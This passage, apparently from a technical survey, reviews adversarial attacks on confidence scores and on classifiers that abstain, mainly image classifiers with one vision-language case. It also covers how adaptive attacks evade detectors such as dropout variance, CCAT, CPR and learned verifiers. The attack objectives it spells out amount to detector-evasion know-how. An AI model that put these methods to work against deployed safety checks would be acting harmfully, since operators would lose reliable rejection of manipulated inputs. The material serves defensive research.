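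The damage was also large with a fixed threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues fixed the threshold at a level that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, when accepting every answer would have given 50%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that an attack aimed at this score made abstaining worse than answering everything in all 12 combinations.

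An attack that leaves the model's text identical can still change the probabilities of words the model did not choose. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter attack that had to keep the whole probability distribution over the next word close to the original at every position. For one of the trained classifiers, the stricter attack still did an average of 62% of the original attack's damage.

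Results were more mixed for longer answers, which had a median length of 77 to 97 tokens (words or parts of words) on three models and 25.5 on the fourth. Two trained classifiers kept an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62 on two of the models. Their AUROC fell below 0.5 on the other two, and none of the properties that Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined explained the difference.

### What the attacker needs

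| Attack | Access to the model | Knowledge about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, black-box (Galil and El-Yaniv) | Predicted classes, plus gradients from other networks for the same task | True classes |
| ACE, white-box (Galil and El-Yaniv) | Gradients | True classes |
| Over-confidence (Ledda and colleagues) | Gradients | None |
| Black-box attacks (Obadinma and colleagues) | Class probabilities, through repeated queries | True classes for maximum miscalibration only |
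| Uncertainty attacks (Kopetzki and colleagues) | Gradients | Which inputs are unfamiliar |
| Entropy attacks (Arce and colleagues) | Gradients and sampled weights | Which inputs are unfamiliar |
| Attack on generated answers (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | Gradients | Correctness of answers, or none |

These experiments show that a confidence score can fail while accuracy stays the same, but none of them measured how often real attackers have the access listed here. Anyone can compute the gradients of a model whose weights are public. For a private model, an attacker must use queries or perturbations computed on other models, and the results vary widely. Perturbations computed on ResNet50 networks worked well against another ResNet50 trained on the same data, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that perturbations for one vision-language model transferred poorly to another.

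Another experiment tested how an attacker's access affects a separate model that judges whether each answer is correct. Without an attack, the judge's average AUROC was 0.66. It fell to 0.57 on images that the attacker had altered using only the answering model, to 0.48 when the attacker could query the judge's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker could use the judge's gradients. A second model is therefore useful only if the attacker cannot access its scores or gradients.

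Arce and colleagues similarly found that an attack's success can depend on what the attacker knows about the model. In a test on wine data, attackers who did not know the network's architecture could shift its predictions almost as well as those who did. But in a linear regression on artificial data, an attacker with different training data and prior assumptions could not raise the model's uncertainty at any attack budget.

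The experiments with ACE also assume that the attacker can alter every image. Someone who controls only a few inputs would do much less damage to the overall ranking, though that may not matter if the goal is to get those few accepted. Altering every image could also reveal the attack to an operator who monitors coverage as well as accuracy. ACE lowers confidence on the images that the model classifies correctly, about three-quarters of the ImageNet images, so coverage at a fixed threshold could fall sharply unless the attacker raises enough other scores to keep it steady. Galil and El-Yaniv reset the threshold to compare models at equal coverage and do not report this effect.

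## Adaptive tests of defences that reject inputs

Most of the networks in those experiments had no defence against adversarial inputs. Researchers have also designed systems to reject such inputs, and many of these looked effective until someone attacked the rejection rule along with the classifier.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven recent papers. A classifier with such a detector is a selective classifier, since it abstains on every image that the detector flags. Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers:

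- an unaware attacker, who does not know that there is a detector
- an informed attacker, who knows the detector and all its parameters
- a partly informed attacker, who knows how the designers trained the system and practises on a copy

Their attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

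The constant c balances the size of the change against reaching class t, and κ sets how far t must lead the other classes. An informed attacker rewrites the second part so that it also falls when the detector accepts the image. A useful detector should force this attacker to make larger changes.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the unaware attacker. Against the informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the informed attacker could evade all ten with changes that a person would not notice. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes needed to evade four of the detectors.

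| Detector | Dataset | Attacks detected, unaware attacker | Change needed without detector | Change needed by informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector network reading hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
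| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detector that reads hidden layers caught 99% of attacks made with older, simpler methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Another detector worked on MNIST because the images' border pixels are almost always exactly 0, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

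The dropout detector is the closest of the ten to an ordinary selective classifier. It runs the network 30 times with random units switched off, adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of the simpler attacks on MNIST and rejected fewer than 1% of clean digits.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the variance-based detector failed. They treated rejection as an extra class, whose score exceeded all the others whenever the variance passed the threshold, and ran their usual attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. The variance is computed from softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of the weight c balanced the two parts of the attack's objective.

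Their second attempt ignored the variance. They fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, producing several ordinary networks, and looked for a change to the input that made all of them misclassify it. If enough of these networks agree on the wrong class, nearly every other random pass will too, and the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they could truthfully have reported that the detector caught most attacks by someone who knew how it worked.

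Dropout still did better than the other detectors. On CIFAR-10 it made the attacker change images about five times as much, though the changes remained imperceptible, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence they had not completely broken. Galil and El-Yaniv later found that dropout barely protected the ranking of confidence scores. The two results are compatible because an attacker needs nearly all the random passes to agree on a wrong class to get an error accepted, but not to spoil the ranking.

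Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test their detectors against strong iterative attacks, to show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it, and to test on more than MNIST. They also asked designers to report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate and to release their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done. Later work on rejection has largely adopted this approach, but the attacks it uses still vary in strength.

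### A contest with no perturbation budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest in which outsiders would choose the attack. Defenders submit a model that takes an image and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the source code and trained weights, and can submit any image, not just slightly altered test images. A model is eliminated if it makes a single confident mistake, which means answering "bicycle" when a panel of human judges unanimously sees a bird, or the reverse.

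The rules require a model to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, which stops defenders from submitting one that always abstains. The model also has to withstand every adversarial image from earlier rounds. The first defender whose model survives for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to successful attackers.

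The contest is a much harder test for accepted errors than any fixed budget, but it does not test for mass abstention. A model may abstain on every image an attacker submits, and could win by answering only images that closely resemble the clean set.

Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* contest was to begin with a warm-up using three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that moves or rotates the image. The prize phase would start once defenders had conclusively beaten these attacks. The project page still describes the warm-up as under way, so the prize phase appears never to have begun. One of the organisers' baseline networks, from October 2018, abstained on a fifth of the images, and its accuracy on the rest ranged from 2.5% to 98.8% across the tests listed on the page.

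### Training a network to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is why it fails just outside the budget, since high confidence cannot be sensibly extended to regions the network was not trained on. They propose confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains the network to lower its confidence as an image moves away from the original, so that a confidence threshold can reject the altered image.

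CCAT leaves half of each training batch unaltered, with the usual labels. For each image in the other half, it does the following:

1. Use PGD to find the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class.
2. Compute a weight from the size of the perturbation, λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Train the network to output a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all K classes, with weight 1 − λ.

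The target probability for the true class is therefore λ + (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, it falls quickly:

| Size of perturbation, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% |

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the confidence threshold was about 0.6, chosen to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. If the network has learned its targets well, it will therefore reject an image once the change to the image reaches about 6% of the budget.

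Stutz and colleagues designed their attacks to get past this threshold. The usual attack lowers the probability of the true class, which against CCAT mostly produces low-confidence predictions. They instead maximised the probability of the most likely wrong class, and kept each PGD step only if it increased that probability. They ran seven attacks with dozens of random starting points and took the most confident error for each image.

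The table gives the robust error at the fixed threshold, defined earlier as a share of the inputs that can pass that threshold. The baseline is ordinary adversarial training, also on half clean and half altered images, with the same kind of threshold. Both networks were trained against only ℓ∞ attacks of 0.03.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
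|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in training, but much better against ℓ2 attacks. It also hurt performance on clean images less. With the threshold in place, its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training.

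The differences between attack runs suggest that these tests missed some errors. Against adversarial training on SVHN, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all the runs together. Against CCAT, the best run produced 23.6% and all the runs together produced 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but if each run finds errors that the others miss, more runs or a better search may well find more.

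### A stronger attack on CCAT

Chen and colleagues later trained CCAT networks with the original settings and attacked them by running a separate search for each wrong class and keeping the most confident result, rather than maximising whichever wrong class was highest. They also tried several step sizes. The next table gives the robust accuracy with detection after each attack, on 1,000 test images. The smaller and larger budgets are 0.3 and 0.4 for MNIST, and 8/255 and 16/255 for the other two datasets.

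| Dataset | Smaller budget, original attack | Smaller budget, stronger attack | Larger budget, original attack | Larger budget, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The biggest falls are at the larger budget, where CCAT was supposed to have its advantage over adversarial training. Under the original attack, doubling the budget on SVHN appeared to make little difference. CCAT is designed to make confidence almost flat near the edge of the training budget, which may have left that attack with little gradient to follow. The stronger attack took fewer steps per run (200 instead of 1,000) but made many more runs, for a total of at least 27,000 steps per image compared with about 10,000, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation rather than only from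 the change of method. Chen and colleagues re-tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so their results do not show whether CCAT would keep its advantage against ℓ2 attacks.

CCAT was also evaluated on total robust loss, which counts both errors on accepted inputs and abstentions after small changes. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its loss was 0.723 when abstaining on altered images carried no penalty. The loss rose to 1.000, the worst possible score, when abstaining after a change of up to 5% of the budget counted as a full error. Adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold scored 0.500 and 0.501, respectively, in the same two settings.

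CCAT's designers regard rejecting an altered image as a success, so the score of 1.000 penalises CCAT for working as intended. The change involved on CIFAR-10 is also only 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step, so an attacker could not store it in an ordinary image file. But a change of one whole step lowers CCAT's training target to about 32%, so the network would probably reject such an image too. On MNIST, changes of at most 0.02, or about five brightness steps, could make CCAT abstain on 99.3% of digits. The training target for a change of that size is 55%.

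The loss of 0.723 is harder to dismiss because it does not count abstentions on altered images. Even by this standard, which suits CCAT best, CCAT did worse on CIFAR-10 than a simple threshold on an adversarially trained network.

### Checking whether the answer holds nearby

Chen and colleagues propose a different defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It is a practical version of the selective classifier in their theorem, which abstains in a strip on either side of the decision boundary. CPR starts with an adversarially trained network and handles each input x as follows:

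1. Ask the network for its predicted class.
2. Starting from x, take a few PGD steps that lower the probability of that class, without going farther than a small radius from x.
3. Ask the network for its prediction at the end point, T(x).
4. If the two predictions differ, abstain. If they agree, give the predicted class.

Chen and colleagues chose CPR's search radius so that CPR rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with a target of 1% on MNIST. The radius was 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the search took ten steps, and 0.1 on MNIST. The theorem assumes an exact search of the whole neighbourhood, but CPR uses PGD, which can miss a point where the prediction changes, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to CPR.

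An attack on CPR has to serve two aims, because the loss counts both accepted errors and abstentions after small changes. To get a wrong class j accepted, the attacker needs an image z that the network assigns to j both before and after CPR's own search. The attacker therefore maximises

log p_j(z) + log p_j(T(z))

within the full budget. To force an abstention, the attacker works within the smaller budget αε and wants the predictions to disagree. One way is to maximise

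log p_j(z) − log p_j(T(z))

for each class j in turn. A simpler way is to lower the network's confidence in every class, since CPR's search will then easily tip the prediction into another one.

Both formulas contain T(z), which is the result of a PGD search and has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues run the search to compute T(z), but assume T(z) = z when they compute the gradient. This is a reasonable approximation if the radius is small.

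Several attacks were needed to find the weaknesses. On SVHN, CPR's robust accuracy with detection was 64.2% under standard AutoAttack and 56.7% under the attack designed for CPR. Most of the drop came from aiming for a confident error, since an attack that did this but ignored T(z) reduced accuracy to 57.5%. For forced abstention on MNIST, the best method depended on how the underlying network was trained. Against one network, lowering confidence left 50.9% of digits unaffected, while lowering it at both z and T(z) left 12.3%. Against the other, the attack that made the two predictions disagree left 0.4%.

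The next table compares the defences on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on clean and altered images. The loss counts an abstention as a full error if the image was changed by up to 5% of the budget.

| Defence | Total robust loss at 8/255 | Total robust loss at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.501 | 0.895 |
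| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.781 |

Without a reject option, the adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.524 at 8/255. A confidence threshold lowered this loss by only about two percentage points, and CPR lowered it by nine. At 16/255, the threshold did not help, and even with CPR, an attacker could cause an error on about four images in five.

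CPR did far better on MNIST when the budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Its loss was about 0.10 to 0.13, while adversarial training with a confidence threshold had a loss of 1.000. The choice of radius probably explains much of this. If a network resists changes of up to 0.3 and CPR rejects anything within 0.1 of the boundary, an attack needs a change of more than 0.4, just beyond the budget, to cause an accepted error. On CIFAR-10, the same sum is 8/255 + 1.4/255 = 9.4/255, far below the budget of 16/255. A larger radius would cover more of the budget but also reject more clean images.

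The protection has drawbacks. CPR needs ten extra forward and backward passes for every image. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, it did worse than a confidence threshold when the loss also penalised abstentions on images with fairly large perturbations (0.133 against 0.097 for adversarial training). On clean CIFAR-10 images, it rejected 9.6% and misclassified about 11% of the rest, while the confidence threshold rejected 13.0% and misclassified 9.5% of the rest. CPR also gives only an accept-or-reject decision, not a score, so an operator who wants different coverage has to change the radius instead of a threshold.

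CPR's designers wrote the attacks used to test it, as CCAT's designers did at first. CPR's designers tried several attacks, starting points and step sizes, but they trained each network only once. CCAT's designers had also used several attacks and many restarts, but a different search still removed most of its apparent robustness on SVHN at the larger budget.

### Learning when to abstain

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang et al., 2022) describes an abstention rule that is trained together with the classifier. The method uses two quantities. Ordinary confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts, and "true confidence" is the probability that it gives to the true class. If a network predicts a class with 70% confidence and is right, its true confidence is also 70%. If it is wrong, its true confidence is at most 30%. True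 confidence would therefore show whether the prediction is correct whenever ordinary confidence is above 50%.

The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so Pang and colleagues train an extra output, A(x), to estimate whether the predicted class is correct. A(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ideally it would be 1 for a correct answer and much lower for an error. The system multiplies A(x) by the ordinary confidence and rejects the input if the product is low. How reliably this separates correct answers from errors therefore depends on the accuracy of A(x), which an attacker can also alter.

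Chen and colleagues attacked the product by searching for images on which both A(x) and the probability of a wrong class were high. In these tests, the learned correction gave almost no benefit over ordinary confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method had a total robust loss of 0.513, slightly worse than the 0.501 of a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network. At 16/255, it did slightly better than the threshold, with a loss of 0.887 against 0.895.

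Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it safe*, train a classifier jointly with the region of the input space in which it should abstain. The network learns abstention as one of its outputs during adversarial training, so there is no separate score to correct afterwards. They reported that this made the classifier more accurate and more robust. Chen and colleagues describe the method but did not re-test it, so their stronger attacks provide no evidence for or against it.

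### A detector from 2026

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to correctly label images that PGD has altered to fool both networks. In use, the classifier names a class, and the system abstains if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The threshold differs by class and rejects about 5% of clean images.

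They tested the verifier and four simpler detectors with attacks aimed at each one's own score. The bypass rate is the share of altered images that fool the classifier and also get past the detector. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the rates were:

| Detector | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% |
| Classifier fitted to internal activity | 98.0% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99.3% |
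| Highest softmax probability | 99.4% |
| Distance from the typical features of each class | 100% |

The last row agrees with confidence-thresholded tests on CIFAR-10 by Stutz and colleagues in 2020, where a detector based on the same kind of distance had a robust error of 94.1% at a budget of 0.03. Detectors that use only an ordinary network's scores or features offer almost no protection once the attacker includes the detector in the objective.

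Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from training it against attacks on itself. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in a single comparison. The method's other new element, which made the training images resemble the target class inside the network, slightly improved accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. Without it, the average bypass rate was 51.1%.

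The remaining weakness is large. The classifier gets about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and attacks on those images nearly always fool it. The bypass rate is 57%, so the whole system can classify an image correctly and also catch the attack on it for only about 40% of the test images. The adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' tests classified 47.6% correctly under attack at the same budget without abstaining, though it was right on only 85% of clean images. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it fits Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

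These are good tests by Carlini and Wagner's criteria. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack the rejection score directly, check that every altered image stays within the budget, use three datasets and release their code. They also report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which was 21.5% on CIFAR-10. This one paper doesn't show how carefully other 2026 detection papers test their methods.

A stronger attacker could bypass the defence more often than these tests show. The three ℓ∞ attacks had bypass rates within half a percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10, but all three searched for the same kind of image, so their agreement does not rule out that a different objective would work better. Each attack also targeted one assigned wrong class. An attacker who only needs the defence to accept a wrong prediction could try all nine wrong classes and keep any that worked.

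With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the bypass rate rose to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to generalise to another kind of attack, but the budget is also larger. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so the ℓ2 budget allows all of the ℓ∞ perturbations and many others. On STL-10, whose original photographs are three times as wide and high, the same ℓ2 budget allows less change per pixel, and the bypass rate was 37.6%.

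None of the attacks tried to make the verifier reject a correct answer. An attacker could do this without fooling the classifier, just by lowering the verifier's probability for the correct class.

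## Comparisons of robustly trained models

Dozens of adversarially trained networks are publicly available. Abstention would be much easier to secure if the training that helps these networks resist wrong answers also protected their ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Adversarial training seems to limit how far an attacker can move the uncertainty score, but even a small change can reverse a ranking. The most detailed comparison of training methods relies mainly on an attack that makes the rankings look better than they do on unaltered images.

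### Why resisting wrong answers might steady the score

In 2023, Ledda and colleagues used adversarial attacks to lower the uncertainty of ordinary networks. Their later paper, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argues that adversarial training already protects against these attacks, so a special defence is unnecessary.

Robust training should also help against under-confidence attacks, which try to make a network uncertain. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of one half. An attacker who can move an image to the boundary can usually push it across, so if attacks rarely change a network's predictions, they also rarely raise its entropy to the maximum.

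Resisting wrong answers doesn't directly prevent over-confidence attacks, because entropy is lowest far from the boundary. Ledda and colleagues argue instead that adversarial training makes a network less confident to begin with, so the attacker has farther to go. Let z be the true probability that an image belongs to class A, and α the probability that the network predicts. Ordinary training minimises

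−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

and the minimum is at α = z. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of the correct class by some amount β, so the loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to one half than z is. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

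This proof concerns the entropy before an attack. In the same example, an attacker who can also raise the probability by 0.2 can push the prediction to 0.94, above the true probability. In general, the attacker can reach z + 2β(1 − z), which is never below z, so a low starting confidence doesn't prevent over-confidence. Protection has to come from a small β, meaning the network's output changes little under attack, and the proof takes β as given.

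Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that they assume two classes and a training process that reaches its theoretical equilibrium. The first assumption matters for the under-confidence argument. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 20% and each of the others about 9%, it classifies the image correctly, but its entropy is 2.26, close to the maximum of 2.30. An attacker could therefore raise the entropy almost to its limit without moving the image to a decision boundary.

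### How far an attacker can move the entropy

To test the idea, Ledda and colleagues measure the uncertainty span of each image x, which is the range of entropy an attacker can reach:

span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ), over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Every attack within the budget keeps the entropy inside this range, whatever its goal. PGD searches for each end of the range with 150 steps. To find the lowest entropy, it raises the probability of the predicted class, and to find the highest, it pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. PGD can miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider.

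The tests covered 23 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. The attacks used 8,000 images from each dataset, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Best known robust accuracy | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Addepalli, 2022) | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 |
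| RaWideResNet-70-16 (Peng, 2023) | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom, 2019) | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Xu, 2023) | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu, 2023) | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 |
| Swin-L (Liu, 2023) | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom, 2019) | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 |

The maximum entropy is 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand. On average, the attacker could move an image's entropy through 15% to 40% of that scale on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. These figures exclude one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.149, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its architecture keeps the attack from getting useful gradients.

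More robust networks tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship is loose. The rank correlation between higher robust accuracy and smaller span (1 would mean an identical order) is 0.44 for the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks and 0.55 for the eight ImageNet networks. A ResNet-18 with one of the lowest robust accuracies has the smallest reliable span.

All 23 networks were robustly trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much wider the spans of ordinary networks would be. Ledda and colleagues rely on their earlier attacks on ordinary networks for that comparison.

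A small span also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A network that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero and could not rank anything. The ResNet-18 in the first row is partly like this, since its average confidence was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. The ranking under attack depends on how far an attacker can move the scores compared with the gap between the scores of correct answers and errors. If a network gives a correct answer an entropy of 1.0 and an error 1.2, an attacker who can move each by up to 0.2 in either direction can reverse their order, even though the spans are only 0.4. If another network gives them 0.6 and 1.8, an attacker who can move each by up to 0.5 cannot reverse the order, even though the spans are 1.0.

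Another test by Ledda and colleagues comes closer to measuring the ranking. As in their 2023 paper, they mixed CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar classes, this time using 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 800 CIFAR-100 images. The attacker lowered the entropy of only the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on six networks. Under an attack at 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 on five of them and to 0.35 on the sixth, the WideResNet with the largest span.

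Five of the networks kept a useful ranking but lost about half of their advantage over chance. The attacker could have done more damage by also raising the entropy of the networks' predictions on familiar images.

### An adversarially trained network under ACE

ACE attacks the confidence ranking directly by raising confidence in errors and lowering it in correct answers. In the supplement to their paper, Galil and El-Yaniv used it against an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training developed to improve image recognition. The table compares this network with an ordinary EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. The values are AURC × 1,000, and the last two rows are reference points calculated from each network's error rate.

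| Attack | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Random ranking | 223 | 234 |
| Complete reversal | 558 | 574 |

Adversarial training helped against weaker attacks, although Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it brought no significant gain. Their conclusion holds at the largest white-box budget, ε = 0.005, where ACE almost completely reversed both the AdvProp ranking and the ordinary one. At a tenth of that budget, the AdvProp ranking stayed better than random, while the ordinary one became worse than random. AdvProp also halved the rise in AURC under the black-box attack at ε = 0.005.

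They suspect that adversarial training focuses on the large changes needed to cross a decision boundary and doesn't protect against smaller changes in the score. Training on ACE's perturbations, or on a range of smaller budgets, might therefore work better. Obadinma and colleagues have since proposed a defence of this kind, which trains on their maximum miscalibration attack.

These results are compatible with the moderate spans on RobustBench, because AURC depends on the order of the images, while the span measures how far each image's entropy can move. The networks also differ. The RobustBench networks for ImageNet were trained to withstand the budget they faced, 4/255, which is about three times the largest white-box budget in the ACE test. Neither paper applied both tests to the same network, so it is unknown whether ACE would also reverse the ranking of the strongest RobustBench models.

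### A benchmark of seven training methods

Sournac and colleagues compared six existing methods of adversarial training and one of their own. They trained a large network (WideResNet-34-10) and a smaller one (PreActResNet-18) on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated each combination with four kinds of data augmentation, the random alterations that help a network generalise, and with three random seeds. The existing methods are:

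- AT, ordinary adversarial training
- TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which also perturb the network's weights during training
- IKL-AT, which resembles TRADES but measures the differences with an "improved" Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence
- TRADES-EMFF, which combines evidence from several sets of features inside the network

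The last row of the table below shows the paper's own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). The results are for the large network on CIFAR-10, averaged over the augmentations. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and all figures are percentages. The first two columns average the results on clean and attacked images, and the other two show AUGRC for clean and attacked images separately.

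| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 68.05 | 7.85 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| AT-AWP | 68.07 | 8.02 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| TRADES | 68.53 | 8.49 | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29 | 7.68 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 8.00 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 68.55 | 8.51 | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| EV-AT | 71.84 | 6.52 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not reliably bring better abstention. One of their examples is IKL-AT, which is more accurate than AT (69.90 against 68.05) but has a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). This disadvantage comes entirely from clean images, since IKL-AT has the better AUGRC on attacked images (last two columns).

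With the basic augmentation, TRADES classified more attacked images correctly than AT (52.92% against 51.63%) but had a worse AUGRC (12.82 against 12.32).

The existing methods had low coverage at a fixed risk. With AugMix, an augmentation meant to make networks robust to ordinary corruption, IKL-AT could answer 23% of attacked images at a 5% risk. TRADES-AWP could answer 26% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. A perfect ranking of IKL-AT's answers would have raised its coverage to nearly 60%.

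### How evidential adversarial training works

EV-AT combines adversarial training with an evidential network, in which α_k is the evidence for class k plus 1, S is the sum of the α_k, and the expected probability of class k is α_k / S. The loss adds a term for clean images to one that compares each clean image with an attacked version:

loss = clean loss + β · D(η, η′)

Here η_k = log α_k on the clean image, η′_k is the same quantity on the attacked image, and D is the improved KL divergence from IKL-AT. The weight β is 20 (it is unrelated to the β in the proof above). For an image of class y, the clean loss is

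−log(α_y / S) + λ · KL(α̃)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, applied to the expected probability of the true class. (The list of training settings includes a closely related loss, the expected negative log-likelihood.) The second term removes the evidence for the true class and penalises the remaining evidence, which supports wrong classes. Its weight λ grows to at most 0.1 during training.

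PGD creates the attacked version by searching for the perturbation that maximizes D. This is the perturbation that changes the evidence most, whether or not it changes the predicted class.

Logarithms are used because the softmax of η then gives exactly the expected probabilities. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack changes each η_k by at most ρ, then S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, and each expected probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, an expected probability of 82% could not fall below 67%.

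The training doesn't establish any value of ρ for a new image, so this is not a guarantee against attacks. The bound relating changes in probability to changes in entropy is also loose. Moving 10% of the probability among ten classes could change the entropy by as much as 0.54 under this bound, nearly a quarter of the scale. Keeping the score steady only preserves the ranking that the network already had, so a confident error on a clean image remains a confident error. Unlike CCAT, EV-AT has no term to raise uncertainty on altered images.

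### What the ablations show

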